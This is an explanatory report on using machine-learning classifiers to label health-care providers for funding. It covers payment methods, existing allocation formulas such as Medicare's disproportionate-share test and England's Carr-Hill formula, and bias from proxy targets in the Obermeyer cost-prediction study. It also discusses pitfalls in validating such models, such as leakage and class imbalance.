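# Classifying health-care providers by machine learning to allocate resources: effects on equity and how to check them

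## How health systems label providers and fund them by label

Health systems sort providers (the clinicians, clinics and hospitals that deliver care and are paid for it) into categories, and the category often decides who gets extra money, supplies or inspections. A government may class a hospital as a safety-net provider, broadly one that mainly serves people who are poor, uninsured or otherwise short of care, and pay it a supplement. An insurer may class a clinic as high risk and send an auditor. Officials usually assign such labels by a fixed rule, such as a minimum share of low-income patients. A machine-learning model can instead learn from providers whose category officials already know, then use billing and service records to assign categories to the rest. The practical question is whether labels made this way move care towards the people who get least of it.

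### Who pays providers, and how

The payer may be a health ministry, a national insurance fund, a private insurer or a charity, and patients often pay something themselves. *How do healthcare providers respond to multiple funding flows?* (Barasa, Mathauer and colleagues, 2021) describes the main payment methods and the incentive each creates. Under fee-for-service, the payer pays for every test, filling or consultation, so a provider earns more by doing more, sometimes more than patients need. Under capitation, the payer pays a fixed sum in advance for each enrolled person, so the provider gains by doing less or referring patients elsewhere. A lump-sum grant covers a provider's spending for a set period, and either lets the provider move money between uses (a global budget) or ties each amount to an input such as staff or medicines (a line-item budget). Under both kinds of budget, the provider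 has little financial reason to treat more people unless someone checks what the money bought.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, pays by the visit for care at federally qualified health centers, which are community clinics with a special federal status. The base rate for 2026 is $207.72 a visit, up from $202.65, according to *Federally Qualified Health Center & Intensive Outpatient Program Payment Rates* (2025), a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS adjusts the rate for local costs and pays the clinic's own charge if that is lower. The rate is 34.16 percent higher for a new patient, according to MedPAC (2024), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

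Most providers are paid by more than one method. A hospital may receive a ministry budget, insurance fees and cash from patients at the same time, and Barasa and colleagues expect it to favour whichever source is most generous or least troublesome. A technical brief from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) describes fixed budgets for inputs as the status quo for public primary care in many low- and middle-income countries.

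### Claims data and what a classifier does with them

The payment method also determines what records exist. A provider paid by fee-for-service must send a bill for each service, with a date and usually a diagnosis, and these bills make up claims data. Nuffield Trust's *Payment approach* (2018) lists detailed data collection as an effect of fee-for-service. A clinic funded by a lump-sum grant sends no such bills, so a model will often have the least data in systems that run on budgets. Billing data also doesn't directly record unmet need, such as that of a person who needed a dentist and never saw one.

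*Dental Utilization By Provider*, published by the California Department of Health Care Services, is an example of data that can be used to label providers. It lists dentists in the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. For each dentist and year, it counts patients and services under four headings (visits, preventive care, treatment and exams), separately for patients up to age 20 and for adults. It also records whether the dentist worked at a safety-net clinic.

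A classifier is a model that learns to fill in a column like that last one. The counts are its inputs, called features, and the safety-net mark is what it must predict, called the target. This is supervised learning. In *Machine learning in health financing*, an article in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, Mathauer and Oranje (2023) describe it as deriving a function from cases with known outcomes and applying it to new ones. One of the simplest versions multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known cases as well as possible.

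To turn scores into labels, someone has to choose a threshold. Every provider that scores at or above it gets the label. Suppose a state has 1,000 dental providers, 100 of which are truly safety-net providers. The invented figures below show how the same model could perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Providers labelled | Correct labels | False alarms | Missed cases | Recall | Precision |
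|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 46 | 54% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 90% | 45% |

Recall is the share of true safety-net providers that the classifier finds, which is 54 of 100 at the strictest threshold, 0.7. Precision is the share of labelled providers that are true safety-net providers, which is 54 of 60 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more safety-net providers but also labels more providers by mistake. If the state divides $1 million equally among labelled providers, a threshold of 0.7 gives each about $16,700 and leaves 46 safety-net providers with nothing. A threshold of 0.3 leaves out only 10, but each labelled provider gets $5,000 and more than half the money goes to providers labelled by mistake. The model's results alone don't determine which outcome is better, because that depends on how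 much harm a missed provider suffers and how small a payment can be and still help.

### The rules already in use

Governments were labelling providers by formula long before machine learning, and large sums follow the results. Medicare pays extra to "disproportionate share" hospitals, those with many low-income patients. CMS's *Disproportionate Share Hospital (DSH)* gives the main test as a sum of two fractions:

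DSH patient percentage = (Medicare days of patients on Supplemental Security Income ÷ all Medicare days) + (days of Medicaid patients without Medicare ÷ all patient days)

Supplemental Security Income is a cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, and Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A "day" is a day that a patient spends in a hospital bed. A hospital with fractions of 8 and 9 percent scores 17 and qualifies, because the cut-off is 15. Uninsured patients' days count only towards the total of all patient days, so treating more uninsured people lowers a hospital's percentage. Since 2014, a separate payment for uncompensated care, meaning care that nobody pays for, has partly offset this. MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026) reports that this payment came to nearly $6 billion in 2024.

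Medicaid makes its own payments to such hospitals, which totaled about $16 billion in 2023 according to *Modernizing the Medicaid Disproportionate Share Hospital (DSH) Program*, a paper from the think tank Third Way. States must pay some hospitals and may choose to pay others. MACPAC's *Annual Analysis of Medicaid Disproportionate Share Hospital Allotments to States* (2024) reports that the hospitals states must pay had an aggregate operating margin of −4.6 percent in 2021, compared with −0.8 percent for all hospitals. Without the payments, their margin would have been 3 to 4 percentage points lower, so losing the label could seriously harm the finances of a hospital in that position.

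Other US labels apply to places and populations, and bring money or staff to the providers there. The federal government designates Health Professional Shortage Areas where it judges that people have too few clinicians. According to *Finding HPSA, MCTA, or MUA/P scores*, a guide from HRSA, the federal agency responsible, a primary care area can score up to 25 points, with up to 10 for the number of people per provider and up to 5 each for poverty, infant health and travel time to other care. The dental scale runs to 26 and allows up to 10 points for poverty, so the same poor county can rank quite differently for doctors and for dentists. A second designation, "medically underserved", goes to areas or populations that score 62.0 or less on an index from 0 to 100. Paragon Health Institute (2024), a think tank, counts thousands of these designations that nobody has reviewed since the 1970s.

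England funds general practices partly through a formula that weights payments per patient, rather than by sorting practices into funded and unfunded groups. The formula is known as Carr-Hill, after the economist who led the research for it. *General practice funding in England* (Pettigrew, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) describes its adjustments for expected workload, for illness and early death in the area, and for costs that a practice cannot avoid. The formula governs about 61 percent of what practices receive. Its workload data come from surveys in 1992/93 and from the records of 240 practices between 1996 and 2002. Policy@Manchester (2026), the University of Manchester's policy unit, adds that the workload weights leave out patients' actual illnesses. Official reviews recommended new formulas in 2007 and 2016. The government used the 2016 version to fund local health bodies but not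 practices, and Pettigrew and colleagues suggest that this was probably because it feared disrupting practice incomes. A further review began in October 2025.

The fair comparison for a classifier is with the rule it would replace, tested on the same providers with the same measure. No perfect allocation is available, so a classifier that misses a tenth of deserving clinics can still be an improvement if the existing rule misses more.

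MedPAC made this kind of comparison for a proposed formula, the Medicare Safety-Net Index, which involves no machine learning. It ranked hospitals by each measure and compared the operating margins of the top and bottom quarters. The gap was 4.4 percentage points on the new index and 2.4 on the current measure, so the new index is better at identifying hospitals in financial difficulty. This result is useful but narrow, because it concerns hospitals' finances rather than patients' care, and the index is designed around Medicare, while other payers would probably define a safety net differently. Comparing margins may also miss some advantages of older rules. For example, a county official can check a shortage score by hand and dispute it, which is much harder with a model that combines dozens of billing variables.

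### Equal need, greater need, and the patients behind the label

Economists distinguish two kinds of fair allocation. Horizontal equity means giving equal resources to clinics with equal need, such as two clinics whose patients are equally sick and equally poor. Vertical equity means giving more to clinics with greater need, such as those with sicker patients. A programme can achieve both, or only one. For example, a flat grant to every clinic achieves horizontal equity but not vertical equity, because the neediest clinics get nothing extra.

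Yes-or-no labels don't fit either goal well. A hospital at 14.9 percent on Medicare's main test fails and one at 15.1 percent passes, though their patients hardly differ. Hospitals at 16 percent and 60 percent get the same label, so the payment formula has to account for the difference.

Data alone cannot settle how much more the neediest should get, because that is a choice about values. Pulse's *Carr-Hill GP formula should be updated to reflect morbidity and deprivation* reports a proposal by researchers to pay English practices £99.75 per patient for workload in the least deprived tenth of areas and £108.18 in the most deprived tenth, about 8 percent more. Nuffield Trust's *Fairer funding for general practice in England* calls for a new formula that also allows for unmet need. The formula determines only part of a practice's income. Pettigrew and colleagues find that Carr-Hill directs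 more money to deprived areas, but that total funding tends to be higher in less deprived ones, largely because of payments to practices that dispense medicines.

Even when every provider is labelled correctly, funding may not help the patients it is meant for, because the money goes to providers rather than patients. If safety-net clinics in a region treat 60 percent of poor patients, funding based on a classifier with perfect recall and precision would still miss the 40 percent who go to ordinary clinics, as well as people who see no provider. Money that reaches the right clinic also does not always reach the right patients there. Barasa and colleagues describe how a provider may move beds, nurses or doctors' time towards patients whose care pays better. The National Academies' *Health Care Service Delivery* (2024) concludes that general efforts to raise quality may also widen inequities,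 because people with more resources take up new services sooner.

It is hard to tell whether designating a county as a shortage area changes the care its residents receive. The American Institutes for Research's *Impact of Primary Care Health Professional Shortage Area Designation* (2023) found that rural counties with a full designation had gained an average of 5.4 physicians after seven years, with no similar rise in nurse practitioners. This is encouraging, but a count of doctors does not show which residents they see. Over a longer period and across counties generally, designation shows little sign of changing the number of doctors or the death rate, and most designated counties stay short of doctors for at least a decade.

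### What people expect of machine learning

Mathauer and Oranje identify eight uses of machine learning in health financing:

- predicting costs
- scoring the health risks of insured groups
- reviewing claims and detecting fraud
- designing provider payments
- monitoring providers' performance
- designing benefits
- identifying people who qualify for subsidies
- enrolling them

In Zambia, researchers used data from a scheme that paid health centres for performance to test whether a model could identify the centres whose reports needed checking. The results suggested that targeted checks might cost less than checking every centre. In Ghana, a model that classified insurance claims as legitimate or fraudulent improved accuracy and cut processing time. Both studies tested models on existing data. Mathauer and Oranje found few documented cases of countries using such models in practice. They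 could not establish what kinds of model anyone had used for payment design and performance monitoring, the uses closest to provider labelling.

People expect quite different results because there is so little evidence. Optimists say that a model can process every provider's records each year, whereas officials may leave a designation unchanged for decades. They say it would find overlooked clinics sooner and at lower cost, and would leave less room for favouritism because fewer decisions pass through someone with an interest in the result. Sceptics say that the records reflect the care a system chose to provide. A district that never had enough dentists has few dental claims, and a model may score that as low need. The score then reflects the old shortage but looks objective, and a clinic will find it harder to challenge than an official's decision.

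Much of this disagreement stems from the training examples. A model can learn to find small, neglected clinics if the examples include some with the correct label. But if past officials overlooked those clinics, the training data list them as ordinary providers, and even a model that reproduces its examples perfectly will mislabel them.

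## Choosing what the model should predict

Suppose a state wants to give extra money to the clinics whose patients most lack care. Billing databases don't record lack of care, so the state's analysts must train their model to predict something they can measure, such as last year's spending, the number of visits or whether the clinic is on an official list of safety-net providers. Data scientists call this step problem formulation, turning a loose aim into a variable that a model can predict. If the chosen variable ranks the wrong clinics first, a better algorithm or a larger dataset will only help the model reproduce that ranking more closely.

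### What happened when a model predicted cost

The best-known evidence concerns patients rather than providers. US health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to score patients and decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Science*, 2019), examines one widely used product.

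The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a patient's claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

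The score predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

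Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, with lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

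To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, using two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring group under the total-cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was somewhat worse at identifying costly patients, as its highest-scoring group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the total-cost model. The models performed about equally well on the other outcomes, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have had little reason to notice how differently they chose patients.

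Discussions of the same study often include a larger figure. If the programme had treated equally ill patients equally, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. None of the retrained models produced a share close to 46.5 percent.

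Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had enrolled the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions. Having people check a model's output is therefore a weak substitute for choosing a better target, at least when they start from the model's own ranking.

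The study covers one hospital and includes no uninsured patients. Its alternative target, chronic illness, also has a weakness, because the records include only diagnosed conditions. A person who never sees a doctor would score low on both cost and illness.

### Six possible targets

An agency that wants to label providers has at least six kinds of target to choose from.

| Target | Data it needs | Who is likely to be missed |
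|---|---|---|
| Administrative status | An official list of designated providers | Providers that officials overlooked or that never applied |
| Past revenue or cost | Claims or financial accounts | Providers whose patients get less treatment or whose insurers pay less |
| Services delivered | Counts of patients, visits and procedures | Providers short of staff, and people who could not get an appointment |
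| Measured health need | Diagnoses, test results, death records | People with undiagnosed illness, except where death records or surveys cover them |
| Estimated unmet need | Population surveys and a benchmark for adequate care | People whom surveys miss, and groups that lack care even in the benchmark areas |
| Expected benefit | Results of earlier funding, with a comparison group | Kinds of provider that nobody has funded before |

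Administrative status is the easiest target because the labels already exist. A model trained on it can fill gaps in an incomplete list, for example by finding new clinics that resemble designated ones, but officials can't use it to check whether the list was right.

Counting services instead of dollars removes differences in price, so a clinic doesn't score lower just because its patients' insurer pays low rates. The count still depends on capacity, so a model that treats volume as a measure of need would favour a dentist with four chairs and free slots over one with a single chair and a long waiting list. Treating low volume as a sign of need doesn't solve this, since a practice may also provide few services because its patients have healthy teeth.

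Estimating unmet need means comparing the care people get with the care that similar people get where access is good. Suppose that 60 percent of low-income children see a dentist each year in well-served counties. At that rate, 600 children would go in a county with 1,000 low-income children. If only 250 do, the estimated gap is 350 children. This is close to what people running an equity programme usually want to know, but it depends heavily on the benchmark. If 80 percent of children should see a dentist each year, the true gap is 550. The estimate also covers a whole county, so analysts must still decide which clinics could reach those children.

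Expected benefit is the improvement that the extra money would produce. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would gain most from a programme is a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the neediest gain most. This assumption may be wrong for providers. A remote clinic with the greatest need might be unable to hire a nurse at any salary it could offer, while a slightly better-off clinic could use the money to open an extra evening a week. Estimating expected benefit requires evidence from earlier payments, ideally ones that some clinics received and similar clinics did not, and few agencies are likely to have it. Ranking providers by expected benefit alone can also make the allocation less equitable, because people who are hard to reach cost more to help.

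### Pandemic relief based on past revenue

In 2020 the US government faced the same choice for hospitals, though without machine learning. Congress created a $175 billion fund to reimburse providers for expenses and lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government divided the first wave of an initial $50 billion in proportion to providers' 2018 net patient revenue, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Why do states receive different amounts of federal COVID aid*. Revenue was a reasonable guide to lost income, since hospitals that normally earned more from surgery lost more by postponing it. But it was a poor guide to the cost of caring for COVID-19 patients, because it depended on prices and on how much treatment people got before the pandemic.

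Hospitals' revenues differ greatly even for the same amount of care. In *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits*, Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein (2022) used accounts from 2016 to 2018 to compare the US hospitals in the top tenth by share of Black patients with all other US hospitals. Those in the top tenth received $1,736 per day of patient care, compared with $2,213 for the others. A formula that paid in proportion to patient revenue would therefore give the hospitals serving many Black patients about 22 percent less per day of care.

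Part of the difference comes from the kinds of hospital and illness. After adjusting for these, Himmelstein and colleagues still found a gap of $283 a day, which would have cost about $14 billion to close in 2018. Also adjusting for how many patients had Medicaid, which generally pays hospitals less, or for unpaid care, reduced the gap by about a third. The adjustment for illness is imperfect, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But a model trained to predict revenue would learn these differences in payment along with any differences in need.

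In a 2020 research letter in *JAMA*, Kakani and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the care-management study, examined how well the relief money matched need across US counties. Counties with the highest share of Black residents received $506 per resident, compared with $380 in other counties, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (2020), a summary from the University of Washington. But these counties had more COVID-19, and hospitals in worse financial condition, than other counties with the same funding per resident.

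The reason resembles the one in the care-management study. The US economics research organisation NBER explains in its summary *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* that Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, so their hospitals earn less. KVIA, a US television station, reports that the researchers modelled hospitals' payments from 2015 cost reports, and that the modelled relief followed past revenue more closely than the burden of COVID-19. The dollar figures are therefore projections from old accounts, but they are still good evidence about the formula, which the researchers wanted to test.

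The government used a different target for part of the money. Its $22 billion High-Impact Distribution paid hospitals according to their numbers of COVID-19 patients. Researchers cited in Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short for hospitals treating Hispanic, underinsured* concluded that, without this money, hospitals treating a large share of Black residents would have received substantially less than others. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021), a study of 2,709 hospitals, found mixed results overall, but hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents received meaningfully more, as did those with very high Medicaid revenue for their size. Paying by cases seems to have offset some of the effect of paying by revenue.

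Allocating money by case counts did not remove the advantage of richer hospitals. Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues studied 952 hospitals or groups of hospitals that received High-Impact money in *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (2021). Those with 10 percent more assets before the pandemic received 5.3 percent more money. Much of this difference was due to size, and it fell to 1.4 percent after adjusting for the number and mix of patients, COVID-19 cases and type of hospital. Teaching hospitals received 42 percent more than otherwise similar hospitals, and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, received 40 percent less.

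Cantor and colleagues could not include hospitals that received nothing from this distribution, and they left out separate funds of $11.1 billion for rural providers and $13.1 billion for safety-net hospitals. They also give a practical argument for the cruder formula. The government could have judged hospitals' need by their assets or operating margins, but national data on these arrive about two years late, and waiting for them would probably have delayed the payments. In an emergency, an agency may reasonably start with a poor target that is available at once, provided it plans to correct later payments.

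### How formulas based on past use handle unmet need

Formulas for ordinary years have a similar problem when they estimate need from past use. Analysts usually fit an equation that predicts how much care a person uses from characteristics such as age, sex and illness. Each characteristic gets a weight equal to the extra use associated with it, and a practice receives more money for patients with higher weights. If poor people struggle to get appointments, they use less care, and the equation may give poverty a low or even negative weight. The formula would then pay a practice less for taking on patients who already get too little care.

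Analysts can correct for some of this. Policy@Manchester describes an updated workload formula for English general practice that takes account of patients' illnesses. Its developers found that people from some ethnic minorities used less care than otherwise similar patients. They took this as a sign of unmet need and set the negative weights for those groups to zero. This correction is cautious because it treats these patients as needing as much care as similar people and adds nothing for care they missed earlier. The developers also removed differences between practices that might come from capacity, such as having more doctors. The formula counts only diagnosed conditions, so a practice gets no extra money for a patient with undiagnosed diabetes.

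Although the update uses more precise data on illness, it gives deprived areas less weight than England's existing formula, Carr-Hill, which includes area rates of long-standing illness and early death. Death records and household surveys cover people who rarely see a GP and so are less likely to appear in a practice's list of diagnoses.

The Carr-Hill formula gives extra weight to deprived areas, but practices there still receive less overall funding relative to need. By the updated weights, practices in the most deprived tenth received about 7 percent more workload money per weighted patient than those in the least deprived tenth. Yet Nuffield Trust reports that practices in deprived parts of England receive 9.8 percent less funding per needs-adjusted patient than those in affluent areas.

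The 9.8 percent figure helped start England's current review of the Carr-Hill formula. A minister cited it in June 2025 when committing the government to the review (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In October, the government gave the National Institute for Health and Care Research six months to identify a new formula and assess its feasibility (*Patients in poorer areas to get better access to GPs*). The institute could also recommend abandoning the existing approach, according to Pulse's *Further details of GP funding review remit revealed*.

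In March 2026 the government hoped to introduce the new formula on 1 April 2027 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The review has taken longer than planned. On 14 July 2026, nine months after the review began, the care minister Stephen Kinnock told Parliament that it was still under way and would be published "very soon" (Westminster Brief, *General Practice Partnership Model*, 2026).

New Zealand has moved faster, changing its funding formula for general practices in July 2026. The old formula paid practices mainly by the age and sex of their patients. The new one also includes rurality, deprivation and multimorbidity (having several long-term illnesses at once). The New Zealand Government's *GPs overwhelmingly back funding deal* (2026) reports that 86 percent of clinics voted for the package containing the change.

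Much of that support may be due to a funding guarantee. About two in five practices would have lost income under the new formula, according to *Health Provision* (2026), a statement from GenPro, the association of practice owners. The government proposed to protect those practices' existing funding. The guarantee makes a new target easier to introduce, but it also preserves part of the old distribution while it lasts, so practices that the old formula underpaid may wait years for their full share.

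### Rival definitions of a safety-net hospital

Training a model on the safety-net label itself may not avoid these problems, because the label has several definitions that measure different things. Medicare's disproportionate-share test counts hospital days of poor patients with public insurance. The safety-net payments in the pandemic relief fund also took hospitals' finances into account. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients*, a study of how the payments affected hospitals and patients, reports that the criteria favoured high uncompensated care costs, low profit margins and a high disproportionate-share percentage.

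A profitable city hospital with many Medicaid patients could pass Medicare's test but not qualify for safety-net relief. A hospital with many uninsured patients and few on Medicaid could have large unpaid bills and still fall below Medicare's cut-off. Selecting hospitals by patients' race gives another group. In the tenth of hospitals with the most Black patients, Medicaid covered 14.2 percent of hospital stays on average, compared with 9.5 percent at other hospitals. Averages this close suggest that a cut-off based on Medicaid would select many hospitals outside that tenth and miss many within it. Himmelstein and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to all safety-net hospitals, many of which mainly serve patients who are not Black.

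The choice of definition affects patients who fit none of the categories neatly. *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* compared US counties in 2019. Those with the highest share of Black residents received $9 per resident in Medicare's disproportionate-share payments and $52 in Medicaid's, compared with $4 and $20 in other counties. But compared with other counties that received the same Medicare payment per resident, their uninsured rate was 2.5 percentage points higher, and they had about 76 more premature deaths per 100,000 people. A test that leaves uninsured people out of its count of poor patients would be expected to produce this difference in insurance, though a comparison of counties can't prove that it did.

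A classifier with 95 percent recall finds 95 percent of the hospitals that meet one particular definition, but it could miss half of those that meet another.

### Checking a target before training

An agency can test a target with little more than a spreadsheet before anyone builds a model. It should begin by writing its equity goal, the distribution of care it wants to bring about, in one sentence. For a dental programme, this might be "Every child in a low-income family should be able to see a dentist once a year within ten miles of home." That goal rules out a dentist's revenue as a target, because revenue has little to do with it. The number of local children who had no dental visit last year is close to the goal.

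The agency then lists the people and clinics the target leaves out, with a rough number for each group where it can find one. If the target is a count of publicly insured visits, the list would include children who never had a visit, families who are eligible for insurance but not enrolled, and clinics that are funded by grants and don't bill for visits. County health officers and clinic staff can often name places to add. If the people left out are mostly those named in the goal sentence, the agency needs a different target.

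Analysts can take two targets that both fit the program's purpose and compare the clinics each would select under the real budget. Suppose there are 200 clinics and enough money for 40. One ranking uses the number of nearby low-income children with no dental visit, and the other uses the number who went to a hospital emergency department with tooth pain. Two unrelated rankings would share about 8 clinics by chance (40 × 40 ÷ 200). If these two share 36, the choice hardly matters and the agency can use whichever target has better data. If they share 20, each list has 20 clinics that the other leaves out, so funding for 40 clinics depends on the choice.

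Analysts should make this comparison at the cut-off, since a high correlation between the full rankings can be misleading. In the care-management study, predictions of the different targets were highly correlated, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between two of the targets.

If the disputed clinics on one list are mostly rural and those on the other are mostly urban, the agency is choosing between rural and urban children when it chooses a target. The officials responsible for the programme should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to an analyst. Visits to a few of the disputed clinics may also show which target is closer to the truth. At least one of the two targets should come from outside the billing records, such as from a household survey or school dental checks, because two targets drawn from the same claims could agree almost perfectly and both miss the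 children who never saw a dentist.

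## Training a provider classifier and checking its accuracy claims

Once an agency has chosen a target, its analysts turn billing records into a table, fit a model to part of the table and test it on the rest. A mistake at any of these steps can give a high score to a classifier that would do badly on new providers. Published studies vary a lot in how well they guard against such mistakes. A 2020 study that inferred doctors' specialties from Medicare records tested its models on doctors who were not in the training data. Two 2025 papers on California dentists report 94.1 percent accuracy, but their figures imply that the best model missed more than a fifth of the safety-net cases.

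### Rows, columns and blanks

Analysts must first decide what each row of the training table represents. It could be a clinic, a dentist, or a dentist's work with one age group in one year. The choice matters because money usually goes to clinics and hospitals, while insurance claims often identify the individual clinician. If a clinic employs six dentists and the classifier labels four of them as safety-net providers, someone needs a rule for deciding whether the clinic qualifies.

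In *Using Machine Learning to Predict Primary Care and Advance Workforce Research*, Wingrove, Liaw and colleagues (2020) used data with one row per physician per year to study what kind of medicine US doctors actually practise. Official registers rely on doctors' training or on what doctors report about themselves, and doctors face no penalty for leaving an entry out of date. Someone who trained in family medicine but now works as a dermatologist may therefore still be counted as a family doctor.

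The features came from public Medicare files for 2014 to 2016. For each doctor, 2,350 yes-or-no columns recorded whether the doctor had prescribed each of 850 common drugs and performed each of 1,500 common procedures. The columns did not record how often the doctor had done so, so a busy doctor and a less busy one who did the same kinds of work would have similar features.

Medicare's public files also deliberately leave out any drug or procedure for which a doctor has 10 or fewer claims, to protect patients' privacy (small-number suppression). A "no" in the table can therefore mean anywhere from zero to 10 claims. This probably affects doctors with few Medicare patients most, since more of their work falls under the cutoff.

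Analysts often fill each blank in a table of counts with the column's median, which is called median imputation. This is reasonable if the blanks are scattered at random, but suppressed counts are blank because they are low. If a dentist treated 4 children and the median among dentists with published counts is 150, median imputation would record 150 for that dentist. It is better to fill in a low number, such as 5, and try several such numbers to see whether the labels change.

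### Rare categories and flattering scores

Safety-net providers are usually a minority, which makes accuracy (the share of all cases that a model labels correctly) easy to misread. In *Predicting the Physician's Specialty Using a Medical Prescription Database*, 65.7 percent of the 30,544 physicians were general practitioners. A model that gave every doctor that label, without using any prescription data, would be right 65.7 percent of the time. Any real model has to beat this baseline, which rises as the other categories get rarer.

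Analysts can increase a rare category's influence on a model by giving its examples more weight, dropping some of the common examples, or creating artificial examples that lie between real ones, a method known as SMOTE. Wingrove and colleagues tried weighting and dropping, but both improved the results for some specialties and worsened them for others, so they left the data unchanged. That was sensible for a study in which every physician mattered equally. An agency mainly worried about overlooking safety-net clinics could reasonably choose to adjust the data.

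The choice of score matters just as much. Two common alternatives to accuracy are:

- **F1**, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.
- **AUC**, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random true member of a category above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

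AUC can be high even for a rare category that the model labels badly. In Wingrove and colleagues' results, every specialty had an AUC of at least 0.982, yet the F1 score for plastic surgery was only 0.533. Plastic surgeons were 1,795 of the 282,493 doctors in the test data. If a model wrongly gave that label to just 0.5 percent of the other doctors, it would produce about 1,400 false plastic surgeons, almost as many as the real ones. These errors would hardly affect AUC because they are a tiny share of the doctors who are not plastic surgeons. An agency that pays providers by label should therefore ask for recall and precision in the category it pays for.

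### Keeping the test separate from the training

A test score means little if the training data reveal the answers, a common problem called leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites an ongoing survey that had found 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

Analysts usually test a classifier on a single table with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the rows at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested every row once. This works well if the rows are independent. But suppose a dentist has one row for children and another for adults, both with the safety-net label. When one row is in the test part, there is about a 90 percent chance that the other is in the training data. A flexible model may then match the two and copy the label, which would not help it classify a new dentist.

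Putting all of a provider's rows in the same part fixes this. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends splitting by subject. It also treats a sharp fall in the score when analysts split by subject instead of by row as a warning sign. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR archive, a widely used set of 128 datasets for comparing classifiers. In 41 of them the test data were not independent of the training data, and in 24 of those the cause was a shared source, such as the same person appearing in both.

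Some kinds of leakage inflate a score more than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, deliberately made several leakage mistakes in eight datasets and compared the results with a clean run. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised AUC by an average of 0.015. The rise was 0.026 for random forests, which are large sets of decision trees that vote on the answer, and 0.007 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Using the test labels when choosing features raised AUC by 0.019. Using the test rows when filling in missing values made no clear difference.

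Two rows for the same dentist are similar but not identical, so Sharma's figures are only a rough guide to the effect of having the same dentists in the training and test data. Roth ran a larger set of experiments on 2,047 datasets and also found that careless preprocessing did little harm. Picking the best of several model settings by their test scores did much more harm, inflating those scores by about 4 points on average.

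Roth also tested how random splits can hide the effect of changes over time. An agency trains a classifier on past records and uses it on future ones, after billing codes, clinics and patients have changed. On 14 datasets with real dates, ignoring the order of time overstated AUC by about 2.3 points on average. That average comes from few datasets, which may not resemble health claims, but analysts with several years of records can easily avoid the problem by training on one year and testing on a later one.

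### Counting primary care doctors

Wingrove and colleagues tested their models on new physicians and across years. They randomly divided 564,986 physicians into two equal groups, one for training and one for testing. They trained a separate random forest on each of the three years of training data and applied all three to every year of test data, which gave nine sets of predictions.

The model that used both procedures and prescriptions had an average F1 score of 0.876 across the 27 specialties. Models that used only procedures scored 0.821 and those that used only prescriptions scored 0.745, so the two kinds of record complement each other. Pathologists are an extreme example, because they prescribe so little that the prescription model almost never identified them (F1 of 0.005), while the procedure model identified nearly all of them (0.990). For primary care, which covers family doctors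 and general internists, the combined model scored 0.920.

The model was meant to help planners count doctors, including those who provide primary care. Its primary care total for the test group was 3.7 percent too high, or roughly 3,800 doctors too many out of about 101,500. Nineteen of the 27 specialties had totals within 5 percent of the true figure. A total can be close even when many individual labels are wrong, because missed doctors and false alarms partly cancel out. The labels may still be too inaccurate for the government to use in paying bonuses to primary care doctors, since each missed doctor would lose a bonus and each doctor wrongly labeled as primary care would receive one.

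The model's disagreements with the official record may also be useful. In 7.6 percent of cases, all three versions of the model gave the same specialty, but it differed from the one the doctor had stated. Some of these are surely model errors, but others may be doctors who have moved into different work, and a planner could phone a sample to find out. The study can't separate the two groups because it uses the doctors' statements as the correct answers.

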